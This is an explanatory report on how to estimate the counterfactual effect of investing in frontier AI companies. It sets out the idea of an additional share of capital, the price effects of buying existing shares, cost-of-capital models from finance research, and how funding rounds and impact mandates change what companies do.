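# Evaluating the Counterfactual Impact of Investment in Frontier AI Development

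## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The counterfactual impact of an investment is the difference between what happens when an investor puts money into a company and what would have happened if the investor had stayed out. This difference is hard to estimate for frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the most capable level of their time. The money may speed up AI progress or change who builds AI and how. It may also change nothing, because someone else would have provided it. The subject draws on finance, the study of investing for social benefit, and the dispute over whether faster AI progress is good for the world.

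A foundation with $10 million to invest might be offered a place in a funding round, in which a company sells new shares to a group of investors. Such rounds are now very large. In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was close to raising up to $30 billion from the investment firm Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The foundation's trustees will probably argue first about whether the company's models help more people than they hurt, and whether the world would be better off if the company grew. Even if they agree that it does a great deal of good, their $10 million might not do any, because the round may fill without them and the company may then train the same models at the same time. Similarly, if a trustee thinks the company is dangerous,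 buying the shares might still add nothing to the danger. The trustees therefore need to answer both whether the company is good and whether their money would change anything.

### Company impact and the additional share

Impact investors, who invest partly to do good, developed most of the vocabulary before anyone applied it to AI. Brest and Born (2013), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, divide impact into what the enterprise does, what an investor's capital adds, and what investors and others contribute besides capital, such as advice or contacts. A company that makes bed nets has enterprise impact if its nets prevent malaria that nothing else would have prevented. An investor in that company has investment impact only if the investment gives the company more capital, or cheaper capital, than it would otherwise have had, and the company can use it. In development finance and carbon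 markets, this test is called additionality. Brest and Born doubt that many investors who expect full market returns pass it, because ordinary profit-seekers should also want any deal that is attractive on financial grounds alone.

Hillebrandt and Halstead (2018) illustrate the point with a heart attack in *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, a report for the charity Founders Pledge. A bystander who has never performed CPR tries it on a woman who has collapsed, injuring her but saving her life. If nobody else was there, the bystander clearly did a good deed. If the bystander pushed a paramedic out of the way first, the bystander still saved her life, but she is worse off than if the paramedic had treated her. An investor in a crowded funding round may similarly displace another investor. People who invest only for profit can ignore this, because a solar company's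 $100 million profit is worth just as much to its owners even if an identical company would have been founded a week later.

The solar example also shows that replacement can happen at two levels: another investor may replace the foundation, and another company may replace the one it funds. Separate terms help distinguish these levels. *Company impact* is the good and harm a company does, whoever funds it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the investor had not invested. The *additional share*, *a*, is the increase in the company's total funding compared with the counterfactual, divided by the sum invested. If the foundation invests $10 million, but other investors would otherwise have provided $9 million of that, the investment increases the company's total funding by only $1 million, so *a* is 0.1.

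An investment is *substitutable* if another investor would have replaced it on similar terms, and its additional share, *a*, is then near zero. But *a* can exceed 1 if one investor's example draws in others. The Packard Foundation hoped for something like this when it put $1 million of equity and a $10 million low-interest loan into the forestry firm EcoTrust. According to Brest and Born, the foundation's main reason was to show mainstream investors that sustainable forestry could make a profit.

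Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so *a* is always an estimate. Hillebrandt and Halstead concede that an investor can never be certain whether someone else would have taken the opportunity, but they consider an evaluation incomplete unless it tries to quantify that chance. A trustee who thinks there is an 80% chance that others would replace the whole sum, and a 20% chance that nobody would replace any of it, should use an *a* of 0.2.

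Some investors instead want to own companies whose conduct fits their values, whether or not owning them changes anything. A later essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls this value alignment and would reserve the term "impact investor" for people who seek to make a difference. A foundation that turns down an AI company because it does not want to own part of the company has a coherent reason. That reason does not depend on the size of *a*, the additional share, which matters to a foundation that wants to know what its money does.

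### Primary and secondary markets, shares and debt

Whether an investor's money can reach a company depends first on who is selling. In the *primary market*, a company sells new shares or debt and receives the money. In the *secondary market*, investors trade existing shares with each other, and the company receives nothing directly.

A single deal can include both shares sold by the company and shares sold by existing shareholders. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the sale raised about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. The remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6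 million shares. The company's founders were among these sellers, and a week earlier *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) had put their planned sales at $1.75 billion. About 98% of the money spent in the offering therefore went to the company. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to selected investors, bringing the total it raised to roughly $117.6 billion.

Trading on the Nasdaq began the day before the closing announcement. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price paid $28.50 more than the offer price, and the whole $111.50 went to the seller. That purchase can affect Anthropic only through the share price and the terms on which the company can raise money later.

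Money from a primary purchase does go to the company, but we can infer little about *a* from that alone. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that investors asked for about six times the $81 billion of stock then on offer, which suggests that many others could have replaced any one buyer. Ehsan also warns that such orders are nonbinding and inflated, since investors who expect to receive only part of what they request tend to request more. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the size of the sale from 825 million to 980 million shares and priced them above the expected range of $70 to $78, so strong total demand did bring the company more money. For one buyer with $10 million, the additional share was probably small, though the order book doesn't prove that it was zero.

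Companies raise money in the primary market by selling shares or debt. A share is part ownership of the company. It has no repayment date, its value rises and falls with the company's prospects, and it often carries a vote. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest. A lender normally has no vote and gains nothing extra if the company becomes very profitable. Both shareholders and lenders affect the company's *cost of capital*, the expected return it must offer to raise money. A lower cost of capital can justify building a data centre that was not worth building before.

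### Who funds frontier AI

As of late 2026, AI funding comes from several kinds of investor, and the available totals measure different things. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* collects many of these totals. Its private funding figures come from Crunchbase, a company that tracks startup deals. They show that private AI companies worldwide raised $211 billion in 2025, then $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an estimated $143.5 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third. Although the quarterly totals fell during 2026, the three quarters add up to more than twice the total for 2025.

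*Venture funds*, which buy stakes in young companies, and *sovereign funds*, which invest a state's money, are the familiar buyers in private rounds. Global venture funding for companies of all kinds reached a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026 (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, 2026). In the third quarter, AI companies took 64% of the worldwide total, and 27 companies across all sectors raised $1 billion or more each (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). Most AI companies in these totals do not train frontier models, but frontier developers account for some of the largest rounds. The lab Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter, and the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May equals nearly half of the second quarter's estimated AI total.

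*Cloud and chip companies* spend more than the venture investors do. AIAIAI.FYI puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, based on company filings. The filings do not separate AI data centres from others, so the AI portion is smaller by an unknown amount. Adding these sums to the private funding would also count some of the same money twice, because AI companies use money from investors to rent chips that cloud companies have already included in their own capital spending. Some suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, was set to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026).

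*Lenders* matter more than they used to. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most commercial frontier labs carry a level of debt, relative to their income, that few other industries would tolerate. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report, banks were struggling in early December 2026 to sell a $3.1 billion Nvidia-backed chip loan to other lenders. A new lender on that loan might be harder to replace than a new buyer was in Anthropic's IPO.

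*Public shareholders* began funding frontier AI directly on a large scale only this year. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models alongside its rocket business, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion when it went public in November, more than all the world's private AI companies combined raised in the third quarter.

*Philanthropists* are almost certainly the smallest group. *A foundation's investments could do as much good as its grants, potentially*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a foundation that grants 10% of its assets in a year still has the other 90% invested, usually with little thought for their effect on the world. It finds essentially no investment funds dedicated to AI safety in the institutional market, and suggests that foundations could seed one to back companies that audit and evaluate AI models.

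Most of this money goes to companies in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI estimates that companies elsewhere have received about $131 billion since the start of 2025, roughly a sixth of all private AI funding. It applies country shares from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey, to Crunchbase's totals.

Compared with these sums, $10 million is tiny, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in November. But a small investment is not necessarily one that other investors would have replaced. If nobody would have replaced the $10 million, the company has $10 million more to spend. Whether that money achieves anything is a separate question that depends on what AI companies can do with an extra dollar.

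### An identity for the whole effect

The pieces fit together in one line of accounting:

effect = *I* × *a* × *s* × *r* × *v* + *T* + *N* + *P*

- *I* is the sum invested, in dollars.
- *a* is the additional share, the fraction of that sum by which the company's total funding rises.
- *s* is the number of days of AI progress gained per additional dollar, which is a very small number.
- *r* is a factor for the responses of rival companies. It is above 1 if they speed up in reply and below 1 if their responses cancel part of the gain.
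- *v* is the value of AI progress arriving one day sooner. Its sign is disputed: someone who expects earlier cures will tend to make it positive, and someone who thinks safety research needs more time will tend to make it negative.
- *T* is the value of any trajectory change, a lasting change in where AI development leads as opposed to how soon it gets there.
- *N* is the effect of the investor's influence, for example through votes, advice or public endorsement.
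- *P* is the effect of what the investor does with the profits.

Multiplying dollars by days per dollar gives days, and multiplying days by value per day gives value. *a* and *r* are pure numbers, so they don't change the units. The evaluator can choose any unit of value, but *T*, *N* and *P* must all use it for their sum to be meaningful.

Because the first five quantities multiply, their product is zero if any of them is zero. Someone who is confident that *a* is near zero can skip the argument about whether faster AI is good, at least for this part of the effect. Uncertainty also multiplies, so if the high and low estimates of *a*, *s* and *r* each differ by a factor of ten, the highest product is a thousand times the lowest. Only *v* can plausibly turn the product from a benefit into a harm, so better evidence about funding helps show how large the effect is but not whether it is good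 or bad.

*N* and *P* are outside the product because an investor can have these effects even if their money is fully substitutable. A replacement investor might have voted differently or spent the profits on something else. Wood, replying to Brest and Born, lists shareholder engagement as one reason owning listed shares can matter. If an investor persuades a company to adopt a lasting safety policy, the benefit could go under *T* or *N*, but entering it under both would count it twice.

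The trustees also need to consider what the foundation would otherwise do with the $10 million. It might buy other shares and donate the proceeds later, or donate the money now, and Hillebrandt and Halstead insist on comparing an impact investment with both. The trustees must therefore estimate the effect of each alternative separately and compare it with the effect of investing.

The identity is true by definition, just as a company's profit equals its revenue minus its costs. Two people can accept it, assign different values to *a* and *v*, and reach opposite conclusions about the same $10 million. They can use it to find out which variable they disagree about.

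## Buying existing shares: how trades between investors reach AI companies

Trades in existing shares can affect a company's funding only through the share price. This applies both to ordinary purchases of Microsoft or Nvidia stock and to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX's resale of its Anthropic stake. Economists disagree about how strongly prices respond to purchases, but even fairly high estimates imply that the additional share of any single buyer's money, *a*, is small.

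### From a purchase to a data centre

The indirect route begins when a buyer pushes the share price up slightly. The company's expected profits have not changed, so anyone who pays the higher price can expect a lower return, which lowers the company's cost of capital. Some projects that looked unprofitable now look worthwhile, so the company spends more.

Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year indefinitely. At a price of $100, they expect a return of 10%. If new buyers push the price to $101, the expected return falls to 9.9%, so a data centre that should earn 9.95% a year becomes worth building. Divestment, which means selling shares for ethical reasons, has the opposite effect. The share price falls, the cost of capital rises, and the company drops its least profitable plans.

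The effect can fade at any step. Other shareholders may sell as soon as the price rises, which pushes it back down. A small change in the share price may not lead managers to revise a budget, and a company that wants to spend more may be unable to get more chips or electricity.

### A formula for the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much divestment changes the cost of capital. The two finance professors use a standard model in which investors care only about the average and the variability of their returns. They compare a market where all investors are alike with one where some investors refuse to hold a targeted group of shares. In the second market, everyone else must hold the shares that the abstainers avoid. This leaves the other investors with less balanced portfolios, and they want a higher return to make up for the added risk.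 The targeted companies' cost of capital rises, compared with that of other companies, by approximately:

change in cost of capital = (abstaining wealth ÷ remaining wealth) × market risk premium × targeted fraction of the market × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and those of all other shares, which is 1 if the two groups always move together. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the fraction of the variation in one group's returns that the other group's returns do not explain. When ρ is close to 1, the two groups are close substitutes, and investors need very little incentive to swap one for the other.

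Berk and van Binsbergen set the abstaining wealth at 2%, the share of mutual fund money in ethical funds, and the market risk premium at 6%. The targeted companies are those in a broad US index that do not qualify for FTSE4Good, a version of the index limited to companies that meet environmental and social standards. They make up 27% of the market's value, and ρ is 0.93. The calculation is then:

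(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 6% × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

This is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. (The rounded inputs give 0.45 basis points.) A company's cost of capital would rise from 10% to 10.0044%, so it would have to earn about $440,000 more a year on a $10 billion data centre. The cost of capital would rise by a full percentage point only if investors with more than 80% of all wealth abstained.

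Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, put these inputs into their own model and get almost the same answer, 0.49 basis points. They warn against concluding that divestment never works, because the effect grows quickly as more investors divest. If investors holding half of all wealth did so, they estimate the effect would be 24 basis points.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in market data. When a company joins the FTSE4Good US index, ethical index funds buy its shares, and when it leaves, they sell. If these trades affect prices, a company's share price should jump when it joins. In data from 2002 to 2021, the average rise was 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. They convert a price change into a change in the cost of capital by dividing it by the share's duration, which measures how sensitive its price is to the return investors require.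 For a share with a duration of 20 years, a 0.24% rise in price would lower the cost of capital by about 1 basis point.

This test can't show much about the effect of large flows of money. The biggest fund that tracks the index held $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so joining the index brought a company few new buyers. Berle, He and Odegaard (2022) studied exclusions by a single large fund and found little sign of falling prices either. Prices rose while the fund was selling. But excluded companies with fast-growing revenue, which probably needed money to expand, were more likely to get the fund to reverse its decision. Frontier AI companies also grow fast and need a lot of money, so exclusion might matter more to them than to the average company.

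### An illustration with AI companies

Suppose that investors with 5% of all stock market wealth refuse to hold AI-heavy companies, and that these companies make up 30% of the market, which is close to their weight in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Suppose also that ρ is 0.85, lower than in the previous example because AI shares depend so much on one technology. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. With the same 6% risk premium, the formula gives:

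(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 6% × 0.30 × (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.026%

A boycott by investors who would own $2.5 trillion of a $50 trillion market would raise the cost of capital by about 2.6 basis points. The $496.7 billion of capital projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for in the first three quarters of 2026 would then have to earn about $130 million more a year to be worthwhile, which is a small obstacle for a boycott of that size.

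The effect of a single foundation is far smaller. A foundation that had 30% of its portfolio in AI shares and sells all $10 million of them is equivalent to an abstainer with about $33 million. In a $50 trillion market, its sale raises the cost of capital by roughly 0.00003 basis points. If the companies cut their budgets by 1% when their cost of capital rises from 10% to 10.1%, the four companies would have spent about $17,000 less over those nine months. A $10 million purchase should have about the same effect in the other direction, so its *a* would be around 0.002. If the foundation held the shares for several years, the effect would recur each year, but *a* would still be far below 0.1.

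### Index funds and price pressure

A fund that tracks the whole market holds every company in proportion to its value, so it doesn't buy more of a share when the price falls. Berk and van Binsbergen, however, assume that everyone who does not abstain will trade if the price is right. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these funds by using a model in which only active investors buy the shares that green investors sell. If there are few active investors, each must take on more of the unwanted shares and will want a larger discount.

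How much this matters depends on how many investors are active. Cheng and colleagues model markets in which green investors make up 5% to 15% of the total and passive investors make up 50% to 90% of the rest. They go as high as 90% because many supposedly active managers stay close to an index or rarely trade. With the fewest green investors and the most active ones, the cost of capital for the most polluting companies rises by 1 to 2 basis points. At the other extreme, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points, and these companies' share prices fall by 2.8% to 6.3%.

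The same correction can be made for the AI illustration, but only approximately, because Cheng and colleagues' model excludes a tenth of companies rather than 30% of the market. If only a tenth of the remaining wealth trades actively, the first term of the formula becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.095, and the result rises tenfold, to about 26 basis points. The foundation's *a* also rises tenfold, to about 0.02.

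| Estimate | Wealth that abstains | Other investors who trade actively | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main case | 2% | all | 0.44 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, highest estimate of ethical investing | 33% | all | 10.6 |
| Pastor and colleagues | 50% | all | 24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, lowest case | 5% | 50% | 1–2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, highest case | 15% | 10% | 18–24 |
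| Cheng and colleagues, future growth | 30% | 10% | 41–49 |
| AI illustration | 5% | all | 2.6 |
| AI illustration, few active investors | 5% | 10% | 26 |

Shared risks can make the effect larger. Cheng and colleagues add the risk that climate policy hurts all polluting companies at once, which active investors can't diversify away by buying several of them. With large climate shocks, the rise in their highest case reaches 93 to 136 basis points. AI companies also share risks, such as a fall in demand for AI or a new law restricting it. The lower ρ in the AI illustration already allows for some of this shared risk, so adding the full climate effect would count part of it twice.

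Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen made the best-known case that prices respond strongly to flows of money. They estimated in 2021 that moving $1 from bonds into US shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. Many funds must keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few investors are free to sell when prices rise. The response is usually weaker when money moves from one group of shares to another, because investors can substitute between them. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate by Van der Beck that each $1 flowing into sustainable shares raises their total value by $0.70.

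Even a strong price response may bring the company little money. If AI shares responded as sustainable shares did in Van der Beck's estimate, a $10 million purchase would raise their value by $7 million, a gain that belongs to the existing shareholders. If the purchase were all in one company, and the company sold new shares equal to 1% of its stock while the price was still higher, it would collect about $70,000 more than it would have without the purchase, so *a* would be 0.007. A company that sold no shares would collect nothing extra, though its lower cost of capital might still affect its plans.

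Index funds may also affect company spending by changing the pressure on managers. *Doing Good by Doing Nothing* (Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used the creation of 55 share indexes in 30 countries to study companies that gained index investors, and found that capital spending rose after companies joined an index. The paper's explanation is that index funds do not react to earnings announcements, so managers are under less pressure to show high profits right away. A similar effect could help AI companies that spend heavily now for uncertain profits later. But the effect comes from index membership, and one more investor in an index fund does not change which companies are in the index. A foundation that puts $10 million in an S&P 500 fund buys roughly $3 million of AI-heavy shares, so its effect through the share price is also smaller than if it had put the full $10 million into those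 shares.

### Moving capital without changing its cost

The debate so far treats the cost of capital as the measure of an investor's effect. Favilukis, Garlappi and Uppal (2024) argue in *How Effective Are Portfolio Mandates* that this measure can be misleading. They study mandates that require some investors to favour one sector or avoid another, and find that a mandate can move a lot of capital while barely changing the cost of capital.

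Favilukis and colleagues' argument depends on how returns change as a sector grows. They write a sector's output as *A* × *K*^α, where *K* is its capital, *A* its productivity, and α a number between 0 and 1. The return on the last dollar invested is then α × *A* × *K*^(α−1). If α is 1, this return is *A* however much capital the sector has. Investors under a mandate can move capital into the favoured sector without lowering its return, and other investors have no reason to move theirs out. If α is 0, extra capital produces nothing, so the mandate affects prices but not output. They think that earlier studies of divestment relied too much on this case.

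Most real sectors fall somewhere in between, and other investors undo part of the shift. In one example, two groups of investors have equal wealth and each holds half of it in a green sector. A mandate then requires one group to hold 75% there. If the other group did nothing, the green sector's share of capital would rise from 50% to 62.5%. But the other group moves some money out of the sector, so the share rises only to 56.25%, half the intended increase. In a more detailed model fitted to the US economy, at least half of the intended effect also remains. The favoured sector's share of capital eventually rises by 4%, and the change in the cost of capital is negligible.

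If the foundation could apply this result to its own purchase, its *a* would be 0.5, about 300 times the estimate from the first formula. But the model describes mandates that bind a large group of investors for a long time, and Favilukis and colleagues find that less of the effect remains when the group is smaller. The capital in their model also moves in the primary market, unlike the money in a trade of existing shares.

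The result matters more for a large, lasting movement. If pension funds with a fifth of all wealth stopped financing AI companies, a small change in the cost of capital would not prove that they had failed, so an evaluator would also need to check how much the companies built. AI companies may be near the case where α is 1, since they can use extra money to buy more chips, but shortages of chips and power slow them down. Favilukis and colleagues' detailed model includes such adjustment costs, which make investors meet more of the mandate by trading existing shares.

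### Paying employees and buying companies with shares

A higher share price can help a company even if it never sells shares for cash. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. If a company promises its engineers $1 billion of shares, it must issue 10 million at a price of $100, but only about 9.1 million at $110. The existing owners then give up less of the company, or the company can pay employees more while issuing the same number of shares. For an AI company competing for a small number of researchers, this may matter as much as cheaper borrowing.

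Acquisitions paid for with shares work similarly. To buy a $5 billion startup, a company must issue 50 million shares at $100 each, or about 45 million at $110. Either way, it keeps its cash for other uses, such as chips. But these examples assume a 10% rise in the share price, which no ordinary investor can cause. A $10 million purchase that added $7 million to the value of a $1 trillion company would raise its share price by 0.0007%. In a $5 billion acquisition, that would save the company's owners about $35,000.

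Falling share prices can cause larger problems. Employees whose shares lose value may leave or ask for more cash, and the owners of a startup the company wants to buy may refuse to accept its shares as payment. A divestment campaign would need to lower the price noticeably to have these effects. In Cheng and colleagues' highest case, the price falls by 2.8% to 6.3%, which a company might notice, but that case assumes that 15% of the market abstains and that there are very few active buyers.

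### Companies with their own cash

Some people who worry about AI risk consider it harmless to buy shares in the largest technology companies. In online discussions of AI safety, they argue that Google and Microsoft have "infinite war chests" and will build the same data centres whatever happens to their share prices. These companies can pay for their plans from profits, while a startup may run out of money if investors lose interest.

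This was more plausible before 2026. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026) reports that US technology giants had already raised $223 billion from bond sales that year. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026) puts the total at nearly $220 billion by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a broader measure that also includes other companies' borrowing for advanced computing. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that this borrowing exceeded $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The central bank noted that strong cash flows had reduced the largest companies' need to borrow until 2026. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), citing the same study, reports that borrowing under the broader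 measure now makes up about 31% of the debt issued by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, describes about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets, including leases, contracts and guarantees. The companies could cancel or delay some of their plans, but they clearly do not intend to pay for everything with the cash they have.

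The war-chest argument is also incomplete for a company that never borrows, because the company could buy back its own shares instead of building a data centre. If the share price falls, buybacks become a better deal, so a data centre has to earn more to compete with them. Managers may not follow this logic closely, especially if they think that falling behind in AI would threaten the whole business. In that case, competition rather than unlimited cash would explain why they respond less to the share price.

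The bond sales still don't prove that buying shares has a large effect. A higher share price can help a company borrow, because lenders know that it could sell shares to repay them. But the largest companies have had little trouble finding lenders. According to IESE Insight (2026), investors placed orders for $125 billion when Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Meta paid only 0.98 percentage points more than the US government on its 30-year bonds. A tiny change in Meta's share price would hardly have affected those terms.

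Lenders had become more selective by August 2026. 金融界 reports that investors were withdrawing a much larger share of their initial orders as companies kept issuing new debt. If this continues, companies may have to pay more to borrow, and some projects may no longer be worth building. Investors deciding whether to buy the new bonds have the most direct influence on borrowing costs.

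## Financing a company directly: when new money replaces other money

An investor who buys new shares or debt pays the company itself, so *a*, the fraction of the money that is additional, can be far higher than in a trade between investors. But *a* can still be zero, depending on how much other investors would have supplied, and on what terms, if this one had not invested.

### What happens when one investor leaves a round

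A company planning a funding round usually sets a price per share and a sum it wants to raise, then collects offers. The round is *oversubscribed* if the offers exceed that sum and *undersubscribed* if they fall short.

Suppose a well-known lab wants $500 million and investors offer $800 million, including $10 million from the foundation. If the foundation drops out, the lab sells the foundation's allocation to investors who had asked for more than they got. The lab still raises $500 million at the same price, so *a* is 0.

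Now suppose a little-known startup wants $100 million and investors offer only $60 million, again including $10 million from the foundation. Without the foundation, the round may shrink to $50 million, which makes *a* 1. The startup may also lower its share price. If that brings in another $4 million, the startup ends up with $54 million and *a* is 0.6. But the other investors may have agreed to pay only if the startup reaches $60 million, the least it needs to finish its product. In that case, they keep their money and the startup closes. The foundation's *a* is then 6, because without its $10 million the startup would raise nothing instead of $60 million.

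Most rounds are less clear-cut. When an investor leaves, the price falls a little until the gap closes. Part of the gap closes because other investors buy more at the lower price, and part because the company decides to raise less. Only the second part is lost funding, so for small sums:

*a* = company's response ÷ (company's response + other investors' response)

The company's response is how much less it would raise if its share price were 1% lower. The other investors' response is how much more they would invest at that price. Suppose that, for the well-known lab, a 1% price cut would lead other investors to put in $49 million more and the lab to raise $1 million less. If the foundation withdraws its $10 million, the price falls by only 0.2%, other investors add $9.8 million, the lab raises $0.2 million less, and *a* is 0.02. For the startup, a 1% cut might lead other investors to put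 in only $1 million more and the startup to raise $1 million less. The price then falls by 5%, other investors add $5 million, the startup raises $5 million less, and *a* is 0.5.

A shortage of other investors is therefore not enough to make *a* high. If the startup needs a fixed sum, it will sell more shares at the lower price and raise the same total. Because the amount it raises doesn't depend on the price, *a* is zero. The foundation's money then mostly helps the founders, who give up less of their company.

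A startup that takes six months to replace an investor has less money during that time, which is still a loss, though a smaller one than never finding a replacement. The size of the investment matters as much as the type of company. A lab may quickly replace $10 million but struggle to replace a sovereign fund that promised a third of a $30 billion round.

### Owning good companies or changing what companies do

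Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model how investors compete to own socially valuable companies. They distinguish investors who want to own good companies from those who want to fund what others would not, and identify strategies that produce both more impact and higher financial returns than the most common forms of social investing.

If several foundations want shares in the same admired company, they bid up the price and mostly replace each other's money. A foundation is more likely to make a difference by investing in a valuable company that nobody else wants.

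Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes have more impact by increasing its profits than by directly increasing the social value it creates. One possible reason is that a company profitable enough to attract ordinary investors no longer needs socially minded ones, who can then fund something else. An AI safety startup might free more philanthropic money by finding paying customers than by adding a feature that only helps the public.

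*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) examines in more detail when a social investor changes what a company does. In its model, a founder chooses between clean and dirty production. Dirty production earns more but does more harm. Profit-seeking investors have plenty of money and will fund either kind as long as they expect to break even. The social investor is a fund with one of two mandates. Under a *narrow mandate*, the fund counts only the harm done by companies it owns, so it buys companies that would have been clean anyway, loses no money, and changes nothing. Under an *impact mandate*, it compares the harm a company does with the harm the company would have done without the fund's investment, so it has a reason to pay a dirty company to become clean.

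The amount of money a founder can raise depends on how much of the company's income investors can claim. They can't claim all of it, because the founder must keep enough to have a reason to work hard. Oehmke and Opp call the amount that the founder must keep the agency cost, ξ, per unit of production. If each unit earns a profit of π, investors will cover all of its cost except ξ − π, and the founder has to cover the rest. The largest number of units the founder can build is therefore:

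founder's own money ÷ (ξ − π)

Suppose the founder has $10 million, ξ is $0.5 million, and each unit earns $0.4 million if dirty or $0.3 million if clean. Profit-seeking investors would support 100 dirty units (10 ÷ 0.1) but only 50 clean ones (10 ÷ 0.2). A founder who cares only about money will choose the 100 dirty units. To change the founder's mind, the fund has to make it possible to build 100 clean units. Each earns $0.1 million less than a dirty unit, and the fund bears the whole loss of $10 million.

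An AI lab that tests its models longer before release resembles the clean producer if the extra testing reduces its profit. In the model, the fund accepts a loss in exchange for either a contract that specifies clean production or shares that give it control over that choice. A fund that buys the lab's ordinary shares at the same price as other investors has not paid for any extra testing.

The fund can have an impact even if a company already has all the money it can use, by compensating it for switching to clean production. But the fund is more useful when the company is short of finance, because its money then also pays for clean production that ordinary investors would not have supported. In the example, clean production would have stopped at 50 units without the fund, even if the founder had preferred clean production.

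### Ranking investments by the harm they avoid

A fund with limited money has to choose among companies. Oehmke and Opp rank them with a *social profitability index*, which divides the fund's gain from an investment, counting both money and avoided harm, by the sum the fund must invest. If the founder cares only about profit and the fund counts all social harm, the index for each unit of production is:

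index = (avoided harm − lost profit) ÷ (lost profit + cost of the fund's stake)

Suppose a company would do $20 of harm per unit without the fund's investment and $12 with it. If the change costs $2 of profit and the fund's stake costs $1, the index is (8 − 2) ÷ (2 + 1) = 2. At a second company, the fund could reduce the harm from $3 to $1 at a cost of $1 of profit and $1 for its stake, so the index is only 0.5. A third company that would do $1 of harm with or without the fund scores zero. The first company is therefore the best investment, even though it still does by far the most harm after the fund has invested.

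An investor who uses this index would rank AI labs by how much safer each would become per dollar, not by how safe they already are. The index is higher when founders care about the harm they cause, because they need less compensation to change, but it drops to zero once they care enough to choose clean production without help. A lab founded by people committed to safety could therefore be one of the best investments or one of the least useful, depending on whether ordinary investors would let them act on that commitment.

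Among companies that can't raise all the money they need, the index is highest for those with the tightest financing limits, other things being equal. Investors can claim less of such a company's income, so the stake the fund must buy costs less.

The model also helps explain why additional investments may remain available for years. Every investor benefits when harm falls, but only the fund's backers pay for it, so each investor would prefer that others pay. In the simplest version, self-interested investors contribute only if their share of the harm is at least the ratio of lost profit to avoided harm. If avoiding $5 of harm costs $1 of profit, an investor would have to bear at least a fifth of the harm, and hardly anyone bears that much of a worldwide problem. Oehmke and Opp suggest that state funds can overcome this free-rider problem, as can investors who enjoy having done their part.

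### Why a low return is no proof

Oehmke and Opp conclude that a fund can have impact only if it earns a lower return than ordinary investors. Accepting a lower return is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the fund supplied something other investors would not.

Below-market terms do not prove that an investment adds to a company's spending, because the company may have been able to get the same money elsewhere on market terms. Suppose a foundation lends $10 million for five years at 3% interest to a startup that could have borrowed the same sum from a bank at 8%. The startup saves $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over the life of the loan. The loan is therefore equivalent to a gift of at most $2.5 million, so *a* is no more than 0.25 even if the startup spends all the savings. If it pays the savings out to its owners, *a* is zero.

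Data on impact funds suggest that new money may often replace other money. *Impact Investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda) finds that impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year than traditional venture funds, and its estimates imply that investors were willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year when they invested. But *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) finds only limited support for the claim that impact investors fund companies that others would not. The support is limited both when they choose a company and after they invest in it. The impact investors in the study did take more risks, wait longer for returns, and put more money into poorer areas and new industries.

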